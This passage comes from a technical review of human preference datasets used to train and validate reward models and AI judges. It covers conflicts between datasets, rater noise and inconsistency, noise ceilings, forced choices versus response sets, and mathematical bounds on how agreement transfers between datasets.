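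To look for biases, the researchers generated 400 principles from a mixture of Arena and PRISM pairs and tested a selection of them on much larger samples. In this table, accuracy is the share of relevant pairs in which the principle picks the response that the rater preferred:

| Select the response that… | Arena: accuracy (relevant pairs) | PRISM: accuracy (relevant pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
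| provides a numbered list | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| takes a definitive stance without nuance | 57.1% (11.4%) | 49.1% (31.2%) |
| emphasises neutrality over information | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |

Only the neutrality principle clearly reverses between datasets. It applies to about 520 of the Arena pairs, which gives a margin of error of roughly four points, so its accuracy of 40.8% is unlikely to be due to chance. The principle is relevant to nearly half of PRISM, where people were encouraged to discuss controversial subjects, but to only a tenth of Arena. However, this test doesn't control for length, and a response that avoids giving information may also be short.

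An automatic search can overlook a serious conflict. Movva and colleagues compared their method with *Inverse Constitutional AI*, taking the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets. They found that 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted the labels, against 28 of 50 for the older method. This comparison needs some caution because they developed one of the methods, but it is still informative that none of the principles *Inverse Constitutional AI* produced for Arena mentioned the preference for unsafe responses.

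Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, mostly test a fixed list of traits instead, which makes results easier to compare across datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash marks which response shows more of each trait, and the researchers compare its marks with the raters' choices:

strength = κ × relevance

Strength is relevance times κ. Relevance is the share of pairs in which one response shows more of the trait, and κ is Cohen's kappa between the marks and the raters' choices on those pairs. Because the order of the responses is random, κ equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of those pairs in which the mark and the choice agree. For the neutrality principle in the last table, κ in PRISM is 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.16 and relevance is 0.462, so the strength is about 0.07. In Arena, κ is about −0.18 and relevance is 0.102, so the strength is about −0.02.

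The toolkit's results for Arena and MultiPref look like this (ranges cover two separate sets of labels):

| Trait | Arena voters | MultiPref experts | MultiPref non-experts | MultiPref, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More concise | −0.09 | −0.27 to −0.26 | −0.32 to −0.31 | −0.32 |

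All of MultiPref's raters judged the same pairs, so the differences between its columns come from the raters. No trait differs by more than 0.08, and the five traits with the largest gaps have the same sign in every column. Experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo therefore agree on whether these traits are good or bad but disagree on how much they matter. The preference for verbosity is about half as strong in Arena as among MultiPref's experts. Arena has different prompts, responses and raters, so this gap can't be attributed to any one of these.

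PRISM's participants and Arena's voters both favour verbose, confident and factually correct responses, but PRISM's participants prefer a more polite and less casual tone. Movva and colleagues found the same conflict over informality using a different AI annotator and holding length constant, so it is less likely to be an artefact of one annotator.

Strength can understate a rare but important conflict, because it multiplies agreement (kappa) by relevance. Refusing to answer has a strength of −0.05 in Arena, closer to zero than conciseness. A developer who ranked conflicts by strength would put refusals near the bottom, although relabelling 1,000 pairs involving refusals greatly changed the reward model's safety score. Reporting kappa and relevance alongside strength is safer.

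### Different values or different prompts?

All of these methods find correlations. Findeis and colleagues point out that several constitutions may explain the same labels equally well, and that nobody can tell from the data whether the raters had any of them in mind. This matters most for claims about what the raters wanted. But even an accidental correlation can bias an evaluator, because a reward model can learn to favour a feature that merely accompanies the one the raters cared about.

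Language models also marked the features. Comparisons between datasets may still hold if the AI annotator makes the same mistakes everywhere, but they are less reliable if its errors depend on the kind of text. People wrote Reddit's answers and language models wrote most of the others, so "flippant joke" may not mean the same thing in both.

Differences between prompts are harder to rule out. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise environmental sustainability lose 34 points of win rate. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. One user wanted ideas for a stylish outfit for a formal event, and the losing response advised renting or buying second-hand. Another wanted to build a website, and the losing response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Indifference to the environment seems a less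 likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. A reward model trained on these pairs might still learn to give lower scores to responses that mention sustainability, even when users ask about it. A second dataset in which users did ask about the environment could show the opposite preference, even if the same people labelled both.

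Comparing similar situations can reduce this problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) does this for sycophancy, meaning inappropriate agreement with the user. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 conversations each from HH-RLHF, Arena and Community Alignment and kept those in which the user made a claim. An AI grader classified each claim by subject and validity, and scored each response from 0 (strongly challenges the claim) to 6 (explicitly validates it). On a separate set of 299 responses, the grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

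Their measure is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

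In all three datasets, raters favour agreement when the user's factual claim is valid, and a good evaluator should usually do the same. The datasets differ when the claim is invalid or contested. Arena's voters strongly favour responses that validate an invalid moral claim (+23.4), but Community Alignment's annotators don't (−2.3). Some of the groups may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so −2.3 is too close to zero to read as active dislike. Even with groups that small, the gap between the two figures would be hard to explain by chance.

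Responses in Community Alignment all come from one model and often agree with the user to the same degree, so 70% of its pairs are ties. Ties alone don't explain its low overall figure, because without them the preferred response is the more agreeable one in about 52% of its pairs, compared with 59% in each of the other datasets.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the annotation procedure contributes to the difference. An Arena voter may just pick the response they like, while a Community Alignment annotator may be thinking more explicitly about values. This is plausible but untested, and Community Alignment also told its annotators to follow their own opinions. Sorting claims into groups makes the comparison fairer, but the invalid moral claims in Arena's prompts may still differ from those in Community Alignment's in ways that affect how people want a model to respond.

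### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Researchers can also measure conflict between datasets without naming the features they reward. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained a separate reward model on each of five sources: the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, and three datasets of summaries, web-assisted answers and conversations with an open-source assistant. They tested every model on all five and found that training on one source could reduce accuracy on others.

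On the harmlessness pairs, the score gap between preferred and rejected responses was measured before and after training. It shifted one way for the model trained on harmlessness and the other way for the other four models, including the one trained on helpfulness. The helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF therefore conflict, and a single accuracy figure for the whole dataset can hide this.

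The researchers also averaged the five reward models' scores and got low accuracy, which they attribute to conflicting preferences. But the models' scores had quite different spreads, and a plain average gives more weight to a model whose scores vary more. The low accuracy may therefore come partly from combining scores on different scales.

Mixing conflicting datasets before training doesn't settle which preference is right. Suppose 60% of raters in one dataset prefer a joke and 60% in another prefer the serious answer. An equal mixture contains no overall preference, so a Bradley-Terry reward model that can't tell the datasets apart will give the two responses equal scores. Larger models seem to do better on mixed data. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture was less accurate on every source than models trained on that source alone. A 7-billion-parameter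 model beat the single-source models on three of the five sources, possibly because it had enough capacity to learn that preferences differ by type of prompt.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, provide a more controlled comparison. They trained the same simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. All four versions then faced the same UltraFeedback pairs, which an existing reward model had relabelled:

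| Training dataset | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |

The **margin** is the difference between the scores of two responses. If the true margin is large, a reward model can estimate it badly and still rank the pair correctly.

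**Connectivity** measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. Take two possible scoring rules, f and g. The training data can tell them apart only if they predict different score gaps for some of the training pairs. Connectivity compares that difference with how much the rules diverge on the test responses, and takes the worst case over all the rules that the reward model could learn:

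λ = min over f, g of E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var_test(f − g)

Here Δf is the gap that rule f assigns to a pair, and the variance is over test responses to the same prompt. Connectivity quantifies how measurable a preference is. Suppose both responses in every training pair are equally formal. Two rules that differ only in how they score formality will assign identical gaps to every training pair, so the numerator is zero. If formality varies among the test responses, the denominator isn't zero, so connectivity is zero and the training data can't determine which rule the reward model should use.

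Pukdee and colleagues prove that margin and connectivity together limit how inaccurate a reward model can be. For any threshold k above zero,

accuracy ≥ Pr(true margin ≥ k) − D × C / (k²λ)

where D is a constant and C is a term that grows with the complexity of the reward model and shrinks with more training data. The first term is the share of test pairs with a true margin of at least k. The second allows for pairs that the reward model may still get wrong because of estimation error, and it falls as connectivity rises.

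The account fits most of the results. SHP has the smallest margin but the highest connectivity, and it beats both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. The pairs in those two datasets focus more on safety than UltraFeedback's do. UltraFeedback ranks first, with less connectivity than SHP but a larger margin. The account doesn't explain why PKU-SafeRLHF does at least as well as HH-RLHF despite being lower on both measures, although their accuracies are close enough that the order could be chance. The margins in the table come from the trained reward models because the true margins are unknown.

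More importantly for conflicts between datasets, this bound assumes that the training and test labels follow the same underlying scores. If Reddit's voters like jokes but the test labels favour responses without jokes, covering jokes better in the training data will teach the reward model the wrong preference more reliably. Low accuracy can therefore mean either that the training data didn't cover a feature or that the training raters held the opposite view of it.

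## When labels disagree, how much is error and how much is a real difference?

When two people label the same preference pair differently, they have read the same prompt and the same responses, so the cause must lie with the people, the instructions or the way they saw the pair. There are four main causes:

- **Inattention:** a rater didn't read both responses properly.
- **An unstable preference:** a rater has no settled view, so the choice depends on whichever detail happens to stand out.
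- **An ambiguous criterion:** one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.
- **A settled difference in values:** the raters understand the question in the same way but want different things, as when one wants a religious reply to news of a death and the other wants a secular one.

A single label per pair can't separate these causes, but three kinds of extra data can help:

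| Cause | Same rater labels the pair again | Several raters label the pair | Raters explain their choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Label often changes, even on easy pairs | Scattered errors that a majority usually corrects | Reasons don't fit the responses |
| Unstable preference | Label often changes, mostly on close or unfamiliar pairs | Nearly even split | Reasons change along with the label |
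| Ambiguous criterion | Label stays the same | Consistent camps | Raters define the criterion differently |
| Difference in values | Label stays the same | Consistent camps | Raters share a definition but want different things |

Disagreement caused by an ambiguous criterion can look the same in the labels as disagreement caused by different values. To tell them apart, researchers can ask raters for their reasons, or make the instruction more precise and ask again. If the disagreement shrinks after the rewrite, the original wording probably caused some of it.

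Repeat labels allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement is real. Suppose two raters agree with each other on 65% of pairs, and each repeats their own earlier label on 90%. Assume that each has a stable view of every pair and departs from it at random, equally often. Where their views match, they will agree 90% of the time. Where their views are opposed, they will agree only when exactly one of them slips, which is 10% of the time. If s is the share of pairs on which their views match, then

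0.65 = 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s)

and s is about 0.69. The raters hold opposite views on about 31% of pairs, so random slips explain little of their disagreement. If each had repeated only 65% of their own labels, s would be 1 and all of the disagreement would be instability. People may remember their first answer, though, which makes them look more stable than they are.

### The noise ceiling

Most datasets have no repeat labels, so researchers often assume that each pair has one correct underlying label and treat all disagreement as error. If two raters each match the underlying label with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

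p = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2p − 1)) / 2

If the raters agree on 65% of pairs, each matches the underlying label about 77% of the time. An evaluator that always gave the underlying label would therefore score about 77% against one rater's labels. This is the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy an evaluator could reach against labels that contain error.

The ceiling is higher than the agreement between raters because disagreements between two people include the errors of both. So an evaluator that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other may still have plenty of room to improve. In this example, an evaluator that scores 65% is right about the underlying label 77% of the time, and one that scores 72% is right 90% of the time. The seven-point gain in measured accuracy represents a real gain of about 13 points.

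More raters per pair raise the ceiling. If errors are independent, a majority of three such raters is right 87% of the time, and a majority of five 92%.

The calculation fails if the raters aren't equally accurate. A perfect rater and one who is right 65% of the time also agree on 65% of pairs. The ceiling is 100% against the first rater's labels and 65% against the second's. With three or more raters, latent class models can estimate each rater's error rate.

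Some pairs are also harder than others. Suppose 30% of pairs have an obvious answer and raters choose at random on the rest. Two raters again agree on 65% of pairs (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), but now no evaluator can match a rater on more than 65%. If raters come from one population and label independently, the ceiling on an evaluator's agreement with a rater lies between p and the formula's value for a. When two raters agree on 65% of pairs, the ceiling is between 65% and 77%.

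Shared mistakes cause a different problem. If both raters trust a response because it contains a link, and the link doesn't work, the formula counts their agreement as accuracy. An evaluator that checks the link and correctly marks the response down is then scored as wrong.

The formula also gives the same result whether people disagree because of error or because of different values. If 77% of people want one kind of response and 23% want the opposite, two people chosen at random will agree about 65% of the time. The ceiling still limits how well an evaluator can predict a random person's label. But the 23% haven't made a mistake, so a developer shouldn't adjust the evaluator's score upwards as if their labels were errors.

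### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Error in human scores also lowers their correlation with an evaluator's scores. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

r_corrected = r_observed / √(R_evaluator × R_human)

Reliability, R, is the correlation between two independent sets of scores for the same responses. Suppose an AI judge's scores correlate at 0.50 with human scores, and the reliabilities are 0.81 for the judge and 0.64 for the humans. Dividing 0.50 by the product of the reliabilities' square roots, 0.9 × 0.8, gives a corrected correlation of about 0.69.

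The judge needs its own reliability estimate because it may score the same response differently each time it runs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured this inconsistency on several text-generation tasks. If the judge will run only once per response, its random variation is part of its performance, and the developer should correct only for human error, which gives 0.50 / 0.8, or about 0.63. The full correction is more appropriate if the developer will average many runs.

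Dividing by a number below one raises the correlation, so underestimating reliability makes the evaluator look too good. If a small sample puts human reliability at 0.2, correcting an observed correlation of 0.50 for human error alone gives 0.50 / √0.2 = 1.12, which is impossible for a correlation. The correction also assumes the errors in the two sets of scores are unrelated. If people and the judge both overrate long answers, that shared error inflates the observed correlation, and the correction inflates it further.

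Researchers also need to choose which kind of reliability to measure. Measuring agreement between different people counts their differences in values as error. Having the same person rescore the same items avoids this, but it can't reveal that a criterion is ambiguous, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can still be consistent.

### Repeat ratings in PRISM

Some participants in PRISM rated similar or identical exchanges more than once. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found 683 pairs of similar exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on PRISM's 100-point scale.

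They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs and that the average gap was 23.7 points. That average is hard to reconcile with only 20% of pairs differing by 15 points or more, because those pairs would have to differ by an average of almost 60 points or more. The count of 136 out of 683 pairs is safer to use.

Two similar exchanges may deserve different ratings, so Ghafouri and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were identical. Only 44 cases remained, with gaps of 15 to 90 points and an average of 35. They sorted these by likely cause:

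| Category | Cases | Example | One person's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A response that just repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

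A non-attitude is an answer that someone with no opinion gives because the task requires one. The idea comes from survey research, where Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot. Someone forming a preference this way could find the neutral answer about Kanye balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

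The analysis included only the 44 cases whose ratings differed by at least 15 points. We can't tell from these how often people change their minds without also knowing how many identical exchanges received similar ratings. The split between the first two categories also depends partly on definitions. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences by whether the content gives people any basis for a preference, which helps explain why every inconsistency on generic content counted as a non-attitude.

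Some of the changes may instead reflect which other responses were shown, since PRISM's participants usually rated several opening responses to the same message. A person might score the same plain greeting lower beside a warmer one than beside a worse one, even if they always ranked the greetings in the same order. The 44 cases are therefore stronger evidence against treating PRISM's scores as absolute than against using its preference pairs.

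Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

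This instability affected the average ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent, so the filter may remove people with moderate views as well as unreliable ones. It is still unknown whether filtering this way leads to better reward models.

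Ghafouri and colleagues say that annotators who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, and that the inconsistency varies with wording and content. Inattention is the simplest explanation for inconsistent ratings, but this evidence makes it unlikely to be the whole explanation, although careful people can still rush ratings of trivial items such as "Hi there!" Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They argue that researchers should find out whether a label expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others, particularly on value-laden questions.

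### Experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo on the same pairs

In the earlier comparison, MultiPref's experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo favoured the same traits, but to different degrees. The dataset has no repeat labels from the same person, but it has two sets of labels from each human group. Comparing the two sets gives a rough idea of how much the strength of these preferences varies by chance.

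Findeis and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals for verbosity. The intervals for the two expert sets overlap with each other but not with those of the non-experts, so the gap between experts and non-experts is unlikely to be due to chance.

It may still not reflect a difference in taste. Reversing a random share e of a group's labels multiplies the strength of every trait by 1 − 2e, so a group that makes more random errors will seem to care less about everything. Dividing the strengths, averaged within each group, gives these ratios:

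| Trait | Experts relative to non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo relative to non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| More structured formatting | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| More formal | 0.84 | 1.36 |
| More concise (a penalty in every set) | 0.84 | 1.02 |

The experts' preferences are weaker than the non-experts' by nearly the same proportion on all four traits. Randomly reversing 8% of labels would produce a ratio of 0.84. The experts may have made more random errors, or given more weight to something else, such as accuracy, which would also make these traits less predictive. Repeat labels from the same experts would help separate the two explanations.

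GPT-4 Turbo favours long responses about as strongly as the non-experts do, but it favours formal language considerably more (0.17, against their 0.12 and 0.13), and the confidence intervals for formality don't overlap. Random error can't easily explain this, because it would tend to change both preferences by a similar proportion, so GPT-4 Turbo probably weighs formality differently.

These are group averages, so they can hide opposite preferences within a group. If some experts like formal language and others dislike it, the group's average preference will be weak even if each expert's preference is strong and stable.

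### Forced choices and response sets

Sometimes one rater considers two labels reasonable. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) includes the example of judging whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may recognise an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may think of a wartime slur. Someone who knows both meanings might accept either "yes" or "no".

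A forced choice requires the rater to pick one option, while a response set contains every option the rater considers reasonable. If both responses in a preference pair belong in the response set, either choice is acceptable, so the pair can't show whether an evaluator is right.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine what happens when people and AI judges resolve such cases differently. A draft of the same study, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, writes the ratings for an item as

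O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the distribution of response sets that raters would give if they were careful. E adds errors such as lapses of attention, and F describes how raters who accept more than one option pick one. O is the distribution of forced choices, which is all that most datasets record.

People and an AI judge can interpret a comment identically but label it differently. Suppose raters make no errors when deciding whether a comment is toxic, and 20% would accept only "yes", 40% only "no", and 40% either. If a quarter of those who accept either answer pick "yes" when forced to choose, 30% of the labels are "yes". An AI judge that accepts the same answers in the same proportions might pick "yes" in three-quarters of the cases where it accepts either, so 50% of its labels would be "yes".

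Different views can also produce the same labels. A recorded 30% "yes" rate could come from a population in which 30% accept only "yes" and 70% accept only "no". In the earlier population, 60% consider "yes" reasonable, but in this one only 30% do. A developer who filters a comment when at least half of people consider "toxic" a reasonable label would filter it in the earlier case but not in this one. More forced-choice labels wouldn't reveal which population the raters came from.

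Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. For each of several measures of agreement with people, they picked the judge that scored best, then checked how well it would filter outputs and estimate how common a property was. Judges picked the usual way, using forced choices, performed as much as 31% worse than those picked using response sets.

The draft describes one such error in a task that rated whether summaries were fluent. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first among the judges on one measure based on forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points of bias. These models are now old, but the problem can arise with any judge that resolves uncertain cases differently from people.

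To get the 31% figure, Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, because the human datasets contained only forced choices. They tried the range of values they had estimated for the judges, which had provided both forced choices and response sets. For fluency, that range was 10% to 53%. Their experiment is good evidence that the usual validation can lead to choosing the wrong judge, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with real raters.

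A small amount of extra data may reduce the problem. In the experiment, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to select judges almost as well as complete response sets did. Improving the question can also help, for example by adding a "tie" option to preference pairs and telling raters exactly when to use it. Without that instruction, raters who see two acceptable responses may still differ over whether to pick one or declare a tie.

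### Majority labels or the full distribution?

A developer with several labels per pair can keep the majority label or the full distribution of labels. The majority label works well when the question has a correct answer and the raters make independent mistakes. For example, if four raters know that a date is right and one misreads it, the developer has no reason to teach an evaluator that the date has a 20% chance of being wrong.

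But a majority label makes a 51–49 split look the same as a unanimous vote. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A. One evaluator predicts 60%, and another predicts 95%. Both get full credit for choosing A, although the second has badly misjudged how many people disagree. A measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence can distinguish them:

D = Σ h × ln(h / j)

For each option, h is the share of people who chose it and j is the evaluator's probability for it. The first evaluator has a divergence of zero and the second about 0.56. Guerdan and colleagues found that using this measure often led to selecting the best judges when only forced choices were available. Swapping h and j in the divergence gave worse results.

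Keeping the distribution doesn't remove the errors in it. If people rate greetings almost at random, an evaluator that reproduces their ratings has learned nothing about their values. A distribution of forced choices also includes the choices of people who were undecided, and it represents only the people who took part. Guerdan and colleagues similarly object that training on label distributions assumes that the raters resemble the eventual users and that their ratings contain no error.

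The case for keeping the full distribution of labels is stronger for pairs where repeat labels or raters' stated reasons show that people hold different views. For factual questions, the majority label is usually better, unless the raters share a misconception. Pairs on which the same raters keep changing their minds are poor tests of an evaluator under either method.

Estimating the distribution of opinion also requires more raters per pair than most datasets have. If opinion is split 60–40, three random raters will be unanimous 28% of the time, so a contested pair can look settled. Even with ten raters, the observed share preferring one response has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Researchers can average over many pairs to compare evaluators, but they can't tell from ten labels whether people are evenly split on a particular pair or clearly favor one response.

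## If an evaluator agrees with one dataset, what follows about another?

Suppose two groups of raters, A and B, label the same 100 preference pairs. An evaluator agrees with A on 80 of them, and A agrees with B on 70. The evaluator may then agree with B on as few as 50 pairs or as many as 90.

### Two sources that label the same pairs

A preference pair has only two possible labels, so if the evaluator's label and B's label both differ from A's, they must be the same. The evaluator therefore agrees with B whenever both match A or both differ from A.

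In the example, the evaluator disagrees with A on 20 pairs and B disagrees with A on 30. If x is the number of pairs on which both disagree with A, then only the evaluator disagrees with A on 20 − x pairs, and only B does on 30 − x. The evaluator and B disagree with each other only on these pairs, so they agree on the other 50 + 2x.

| Pairs on which both depart from A | Pairs on which the evaluator agrees with B |
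|---|---|
| 0 (no overlap) | 50 |
| 6 (independent departures: 20% of 30) | 62 |
| 20 (complete overlap) | 90 |

If a is the evaluator's rate of agreement with A, and d is A's rate of agreement with B, the general result is

|a + d − 1| ≤ agreement with B ≤ 1 − |a − d|

At the bottom of the range, an evaluator agrees with A on all 30 contested pairs and disagrees with both datasets on 20 of the others. A reward model trained on A's labels may come close to this if it has learned A's peculiarities and makes its mistakes on uncontested pairs. At the top of the range, the evaluator disagrees with A only on contested pairs, so it matches B whenever it disagrees with A. An evaluator that checks facts could show this pattern if B's raters check facts and A's don't, and many of its apparent errors against A would then be corrections of A's labels.

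The 62% figure assumes that the two kinds of disagreement are independent, which isn't a safe default because both tend to occur on difficult pairs. Suppose all the departures from A fall among 40 difficult pairs, where the evaluator departs from A half the time and B does so three-quarters of the time. If the departures are independent within this group, they overlap on 15 pairs, and the evaluator agrees with B on 80 of the 100 pairs.

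When a and d are both at least 50%, the lower bound is above 50% only if they add up to more than 150%. Anthropic's researchers agreed with HH-RLHF's crowdworkers about 63% of the time, so an evaluator would have to agree with the crowdworkers on more than 87% of the same pairs to guarantee that it agreed with the researchers more often than chance. Reward models score well below that. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary reward models on HH-RLHF from three different language models, and these scored about 71–72% on unseen pairs from the dataset. If an evaluator agreed with the crowdworkers 72% of the time, its agreement with the researchers could be anywhere from 35% to 91%.

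With ties or more than two responses, the evaluator and B can both disagree with A and also with each other. The lower bound then becomes a + d − 1, or zero if that is negative, and the upper bound stays the same.

The lower bound is easier to remember as a limit on disagreement. The evaluator's disagreement with B can't exceed its disagreement with A plus A's disagreement with B, which is 20% + 30% = 50% in the example. In *Learning from Multiple Sources*, Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2008) prove approximate versions of this rule for other measures of error and use them to decide which of several data sources to learn from.

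### The matching bound for correlations

For graded scores, let a be the correlation between the evaluator's scores and A's, and b the correlation between A's scores and B's. The correlation r between the evaluator and B then satisfies

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ r ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The proof in *When is correlation transitive*, an essay on LessWrong, splits the evaluator's scores and B's scores each into a part that follows A's scores and a remainder uncorrelated with them. The two parts that follow A contribute ab to the correlation. The correlation between the remainders can be anything from -1 to 1, which gives the square-root term.

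If two of the three correlations are 0.8 and 0.6, the third can be anything from 0 to 0.96. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* shows that two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only if their squares sum to more than 1. Here they sum to exactly 1 (0.64 + 0.36), so zero is still possible. *Judge's Verdict* used 0.80 as its threshold for an AI judge's correlation with human scores. A judge with a correlation of exactly 0.80 is certain to correlate positively with a second group of raters only if the two groups correlate above 0.6. To guarantee a correlation of at least 0.5 with the second group, the judge's correlation with the first group and the correlation between the groups, if equal, would each have to be about 0.87.

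*Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* gives the example of a person who drinks more beer and reads more books on holiday, but doesn't drink more beer when reading more. Likewise, an evaluator and a second group of raters may each agree with the first group without agreeing with each other. For example, the evaluator and the first group might both like detail, while the two groups of raters both like politeness.

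If we know nothing else about the three sets of scores, the best guess for the third correlation is the product ab. For example, two correlations of 0.3 give an expected third of only 0.09. When the third correlation is well above the product, something besides A's scores probably connects the evaluator and B. It could be the quality that all three are meant to measure, or a bias they share.

The correlation bound also holds for Spearman's correlation, but the counting bound is tighter for preference pairs. If the order of the responses is random, agreements of 80% and 70% correspond to correlations of 0.6 and 0.4, and the correlation bound puts B's agreement with the evaluator between about 25% and 99%. The counting bound narrows this to 50–90% because it uses the fact that each pair has only two possible labels.

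Both bounds require all three comparisons to cover the same items. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, consider how such ranges might connect variables from different studies. If an evaluator's correlation with A was measured on one set of responses and A's correlation with B on another, the calculation is valid only if the two sets would have given the same correlations.

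### Datasets with no items in common

HH-RLHF's crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena's voters judged different pairs of responses, so there is no measured rate of agreement between the two groups to put into the formula. An evaluator could match every label in HH-RLHF and still agree with Arena's votes at any rate.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) contains a general proof that, if we assume nothing about the evaluator, we can work out its accuracy on the second dataset only if the first dataset's labels, together with our assumptions about how the datasets differ, determine how the second dataset's raters would label its pairs. For example, Arena's pairs could have been labeled by either of two groups of raters who make opposite choices on every pair. HH-RLHF's labels are compatible with both groups, but an evaluator that scores 80% against one scores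 20% against the other. So no method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of difference between datasets.

Researchers can still test how well accuracy carries over in practice. Lin and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter reward model on each of three datasets and tested it on all three:

| Trained on | Accuracy on Arena | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
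| Arena | 74.1% | 54.2% | 66.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 67.4% | 70.4% | 63.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.4% | 58.0% | 77.7% |

The Arena-trained model loses 20 points when tested on HH-RLHF, but the HH-RLHF-trained model loses only three when tested on Arena. The rate of agreement between the two groups of raters can't alone explain this difference, because if two groups label the same pairs, each agrees with the other at the same rate. Differences in prompts, responses and label noise probably contribute. Dataset size may too, since the Arena set had 22,000 pairs and HH-RLHF had 115,000.

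The Arena-trained and UltraFeedback-trained models scored almost the same on Arena, so a developer who validated them only there would consider them equally good. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, however, the UltraFeedback-trained model scored 83% and the Arena-trained one 62%. The HH-RLHF-trained model had the lowest Arena score of the three but the highest score on RewardBench's safety questions, where it scored 74% and the other two scored 52% and 38%.

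Lin and colleagues also compared ordinary reward models with implicit ones trained on the same data. On unseen pairs from the training dataset, the ordinary models won 52% of the comparisons, so the two kinds looked about equally good. On other datasets, the ordinary models won more than 90%. All of these reward models are small and date from 2024. Larger ones may transfer better, but a developer would still need to test them on the second dataset.

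### Which differences can reweighting correct?

Datasets can differ in their prompts, responses or labels, and Lin and colleagues tested changes in prompts and responses separately. To change only the prompts, they trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles, labelled by the same people. To change only the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts, generated new responses with Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4 label them by UltraFeedback's procedure. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) also tests the two separately, and measures calibration as well as accuracy. Calibration matters because a reward model can make more mistakes on unfamiliar pairs without becoming less confident.

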